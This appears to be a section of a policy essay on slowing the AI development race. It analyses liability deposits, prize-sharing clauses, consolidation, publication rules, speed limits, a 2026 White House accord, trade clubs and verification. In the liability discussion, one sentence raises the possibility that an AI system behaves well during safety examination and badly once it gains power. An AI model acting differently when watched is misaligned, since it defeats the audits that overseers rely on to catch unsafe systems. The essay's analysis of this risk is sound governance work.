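Liability would make a developer bear costs that now fall on others. In Tan's game, both rivals lose *D* in a catastrophe whoever causes it, so that loss cancels out when either of them compares going first with going second. Now suppose that the first to deploy would also owe a liability, *L*, if its system proved unsafe. This doesn't cancel, because the other rival would never owe it. Going first is then worthwhile only if a safe system is worth at least

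*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*L*] / π

where *I* is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the system is safe.

In the earlier example, deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each rival 20 (*D*). The threshold is how much a safe system must be worth for a rival to deploy. A liability of 20 raises it from 1.25 to 6.25, and a liability of 40 raises it to 11.25. Tan recommends 40, twice *D*, because a planner who counted both rivals' losses would use the same threshold.

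Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so Tan would have developers put it into a catastrophe bond or an escrow account with an independent custodian before they deploy. A developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing then went wrong. This design needs less money than the formula implies, because under the formula the developer pays only if the system proves unsafe. In the example, that happens one time in five, so a deposit of 8 that the developer is certain to lose has the same effect as a liability of 40.

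Even the smaller sum is unaffordable when the risk is substantial. A 1 per cent risk of extinction costs Americans $44 trillion, nearly 30 times Anthropic's value at its listing. The company's whole value would cover the expected loss only if the risk were below about 0.03 per cent.

Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues for as large a deposit as a developer can afford, because every increase raises the threshold. The deposit is best suited to severe disasters that people would survive, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. Tan expects it to reduce the risk of extinction too, since the same misalignment could lead to either outcome and a developer cannot tell in advance which. This is plausible for faults that an examiner can find, but the certificate would not protect anyone from a system that behaved well during the examination and badly once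 it had more power, as some might.

A developer that expects to dominate its rivals may accept losing the deposit in order to win, as Tan concedes. A deposit also requires an authority that can demand it. The American government could demand one from American companies, but the rivals in Tan's model are states, and no authority governs both America and China. Liability is therefore better suited to a race between companies in one country. In Gan's model of such a race, the risk fell from 75 to 33 per cent when each developer had to take into account all the hazard from its own research, even though the developers still competed for the prize.

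### Sharing the prize

Liability leaves the prize as large as before. Under a windfall clause, developers or governments would promise, before anyone had won, to share the gains from very capable AI. Tan imagines it as a treaty. If the loser receives a share *S* of the value and the winner keeps the rest, going first is worthwhile once a safe system is worth

*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

With the same numbers as before, the threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast:

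| Loser's share | Value above which each rival wants to go first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 44.4% | 11.25 |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

A token share therefore achieves little. The loser has to receive 44.4 per cent before the rivals wait as long as the planner would. Tan's general formula for that share is

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*]

The share the loser needs approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. If the harm to each rival were 100 instead of 20, the loser would need almost 49 per cent.

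The effect also depends on who receives the money. If the winner gave 44.4 per cent to the world's poor instead of to its rival, the threshold would be only 2.25. Paying the rival makes winning less valuable and losing less painful, while a gift to outsiders only makes winning less valuable. A clause that spread the benefits across humanity might be fairer, but it would do less to slow the race.

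Partial sharing looks more promising in Gan's model. If the winner had to put half the prize into a pool divided equally among all three developers, the prize's share of the industry's total value would fall from one half to one quarter. Racing developers would then put 8 per cent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. The two models differ because Tan's rivals face a single choice between winning and losing nearly everything. Gan's developers choose how much to hurry, and a head start improves their chances only moderately, so when the prize is smaller, some of that hurry is no longer worth the danger.

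As in the role-playing games, the loser may doubt that the winner would keep its promise to share. A share of the profits might satisfy a company, but it would not compensate a country for losing its independence. Sharing too much can also delay deployment, because at an equal split each of Tan's rivals would rather let the other pay for it, even when the system is known to be safe. Tan would still err towards sharing too much, reasoning that the world can recover the gains it postpones. The world can recover lost income, but some patients would die before the delayed benefits reached them.

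Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with monitoring, because a guaranteed share would give a country less reason to rush out an unsafe system when it sees its rival about to win.

### Fewer developers or less computing power

In the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan, a merger can make AGI safer because developers with fewer rivals put less into speed. In Gan's model, a single developer would have no rivals and would take all of the industry's hazard into account, so it would choose the same 69-month path as three developers under a common rule.

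Limiting computing power has less predictable results. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a limit can make AGI more dangerous when there are few companies, because it leaves each company fewer resources for safety. Dziuda, one of the model's authors, told the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. A government would first have to know whether the industry was below the critical number of companies. That depends on whether companies expect to gain from reaching AGI, which is hard to observe.

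In the same model, a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed also has merit. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful, and Switzerland is pursuing something similar. But it would also add a competitor, and a government that feared losing to another country might not keep putting safety first.

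The main political objection is that these policies protect the companies already in front. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the costs of regulation and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the companies, but wants regulation. He objects to letting Amodei shape it while Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

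The objection is strongest against consolidation, which protects incumbents by design. A large safety deposit would also favour them, since a start-up would struggle to raise it. Having fewer developers looks good in the models partly because they leave out the harm a monopolist could do to its customers or to politics. Consolidation may not even improve safety if the surviving company is the most reckless one, a risk identified in Polborn's earlier model.

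### Publishing every finding

Gan considers a policy that would remove the leaders' advantage by requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that all three always worked from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would advance the others equally and gain no better chance of the prize. Because the research would make all three developers' systems more capable, it would add to the whole industry's hazard in the same proportion as it saved time. Each developer would therefore weigh earlier income against all of the danger, the same trade-off as under an industry-wide rule.

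Publication removes both the contest and the hazard externality, so research falls to an average of 0.06 per cent of computing power, the same as under a common rule. A lottery for the prize removes only the contest and would leave research at 0.33 per cent.

Gan's result is compatible with the usual view that publishing capability research speeds up a race. Publishing a single finding does speed it up, because everyone who reads it can go faster with the same effort. The result concerns how much effort developers make when they know that nothing they discover will put them ahead.

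Delays in publication would bring back part of the contest. If developers published after four months, a developer could still gain a four-month lead, which in Gan's model improves its odds against a rival by about a third. Secrecy is a larger problem, because a developer that withheld its best idea while reading everyone else's would regain an advantage. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher is withholding an idea. A publication requirement would therefore need enforcement as much as a speed limit would, and might be harder to enforce.

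The developers in the model also agree about the danger. If one of them thought the risk was negligible, it could advance the shared frontier alone, and the others could respond only by doing less research.

Published findings would also reach criminals and foreign governments. Gan's hazard covers misaligned AI but not deliberate misuse, so the calculation omits the harm from publishing how to build a dangerous system, and it also omits foreign rivals. If American companies published everything, they might slow their own race but give up any lead America had over China. Gan notes that limiting publication to American developers would require some way to keep foreigners out, which is hard to combine with making the findings public.

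### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

A common rule removes developers' choice of speed instead of changing what they gain from speed. Gan compares such a rule with the same limit adopted by only one of three developers, while the other two are free to respond. All three start at a research share of 50 per cent, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if the limit binds all three | Part of the common rule's gain |
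|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one of the three developers adopted the limit alone, it would achieve less than a third of what the rule would, even though its rivals would slow down somewhat. By Gan's formulas, a developer that alone cut its research share to 0.06 per cent would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize would fall from 33 to about 1 per cent. Although catastrophe would be less likely, its expected value would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double. If all three had to keep to the same limit, each one's expected value would more than triple. A developer with these payoffs would have a selfish reason both to support the rule and to refuse to go first.

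Rivals do not always slow down when one developer holds back. They become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but their own speed may also have more effect on who wins. When all *N* developers are nearly equal, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With two developers, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must exceed three times that value, and with four, eight times.

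Dziuda and her colleagues are more optimistic about commitments. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's results suggest that this is most likely when only two companies are serious contenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI arguably were in late 2026. In both models, the commitment has to be believable. In Gan's, a mere pledge by all three developers to keep to the common limit would fail, because each would gain by speeding up again.

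In his November essay, Amodei proposed another form of the limit, a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

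Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own 14-day trial would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. The estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so progress slows by less than the calendar gap between training runs.

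A four-month delay would help but would not be decisive. In Gan's scenario, when all three developers halve their research share, they arrive about four months later and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent. The comparison is rough because a waiting period works differently from a cut in research. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants them longer, and prefers direct caps on the computing power used for AI research.

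An agreement on speed between competitors could also break antitrust law. American guidance calls for weighing the benefits of some joint ventures and standard-setting bodies against their harm to competition, rather than forbidding them outright. Gan suggests treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. At a given level of capability, his common rule moves computing power from research to customers, so it does not simply restrict supply. Customers would still wait longer for better AI models, and Gan's model has no prices with which to measure their loss.

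### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the largest American attempt so far to organise restraint among developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The document is one page long and asks each company for four layers of controls:

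1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei called it only "a start". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test.

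Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race in his model, because each developer can still choose its research share and gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord's audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work, though racing developers would offset part of the gain by going faster. Writing the four layers into law, an option the accord mentions, would make them binding but still let companies choose their own speed.

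The model does not measure how well auditing works, and good audits may prevent accidents at any speed of development. Audits could also support a later agreement on pace if rivals could see the results. The accord does not require companies to publish the results, so a company that wanted to slow down if others did would learn little about whether the others had slowed down.

Existing law might supply some of the missing enforcement. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish companies that break a public promise. Cato also prefers letting companies choose their auditors to having the government license auditors, because licensing can hold back innovation. FTC enforcement could give the four layers practical force, but it could not produce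 a speed limit, because the companies made no promise about speed.

Others doubt that auditing will work without stronger government backing. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing's 737 Max as a warning, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, which cost lives. The article argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint of the scientists who agreed to limits on DNA research in 1975.

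### Trade penalties for countries that stay out

A rule that binds every American developer still leaves the United States in the position of Gan's lone restrained developer if other countries race. Countries usually cannot force one another to sign a treaty, but they can penalize those that stay out. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common target price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. In his simulations, only agreements with minimal emissions cuts were stable without penalties, but with small trade penalties, a large group of countries would make deep cuts and have no reason to leave.

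Suppose joining the club costs a country 3 and its own restraint brings it a benefit of 1. Joining would leave it 2 worse off, so it stays out and still benefits from the others' restraint. Now suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. With three members, staying out costs 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would lose by joining. With five, staying out costs 2.5, so the country joins. The club can therefore sustain itself once it is large enough, but it needs enough founding members to reach that size. The members must also be willing to keep the tariff, which makes their own imports more expensive.

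Ordinary tariffs would probably be too weak to deter countries from racing to develop frontier AI. If a country's exports to the club were worth 10 per cent of its GDP, a 5 per cent tariff would cost it at most about 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. That would not outweigh a loss of 5 per cent of GDP from slowing down, the figure used earlier for the United States. A government that expected AI to bring military dominance would care even less about a tariff. Trade penalties also take time to have an effect, and a race to AGI might end before they do.

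Access to advanced chips would be a stronger incentive, because a country that lost it would lose both trade and speed. But a chip restriction would penalize staying out only if it ended when a country joined. China has little reason to accept a speed limit if America would keep withholding chips afterwards, as Amodei's proposals might require. Lifting the restriction, however, would give China more computing power, which would make any later violation of the agreement more dangerous.

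The most recent international agreement has no such incentive. On 9 November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes building safe AI as a "common responsibility". The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Most frontier developers are based outside the six countries, so these countries could not slow the race even if they kept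 every promise.

A club also has to know who is complying. Carbon prices are public, but the speed of AI research is not. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The difficulty depends on what the agreement limits:

| Limit | What inspectors would have to establish | How a developer might cheat |
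|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Where the chips are and what they are running | Divide a run among sites, or get more from each computation |
| Computing power for capability research | How each developer divides its chips between research, safety and customers | Call capability research safety work |
| Waiting period for new models | When training ended and which models do research afterwards | Describe a large improvement as a minor one |
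| Publication of findings | Whether researchers know anything they have not published | Keep the best ideas secret |

Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, but it can miss progress from better algorithms, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains. A waiting period addresses speed more directly but would require inspectors inside a rival power's laboratories.

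### The case against slowing down

The economist Tyler Cowen opposes slowing AI development in America. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, Cowen (2026) warns that America's enemies will not put brakes on AI, though he accepts that governments will find it tempting to do so. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) responded to a call for a voluntary pause. He argued that a pause would harm national security, drive talented people out of innovative American companies and accomplish little. He also expected it to bring in Congress and turn AI into a partisan issue. He asked what proof would ever be enough to let progress resume, and feared that politicians would extend the delay indefinitely.

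Any open-ended pause raises the serious question of when to resume. A waiting period answers part of it, because it ends on a set date unless an agency acts. But the agency could keep extending it, and would have the same trouble deciding when a model was safe enough. A government also risks little blame for a cure that arrives late, since the patients who die in the meantime do not know that an earlier cure would have saved them.

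Sceptics also point to past warnings. The Blaze notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and impersonation. The model now looks primitive, and the feared harm was slight compared with what later models made possible in medicine and mathematics. This is a good reason to ask for evidence with each new warning, but it is less relevant to systems that can already attack other companies' computers, which GPT-2 could not do.

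Cowen has also challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people concerned with AI safety have mostly given him optimistic advice about AI companies, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. Someone can consistently expect AI to be both profitable and dangerous. Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

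The main disagreement is over what rivals would do. If they will race anyway, Gan's comparison supports much of Cowen's case, since a country that slows alone gives up most of its chance of winning and gains only a fraction of the safety. Lifland agrees that a domestic slowdown is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and criticises Amodei for seeming to expect that a year or two of domestic restraint could achieve this.

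Yet Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from Cowen. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Cowen treats China's refusal as a reason not to start, while Lifland thinks America has to make an offer that involves real sacrifice to find out whether China would refuse. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, Lifland would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing.
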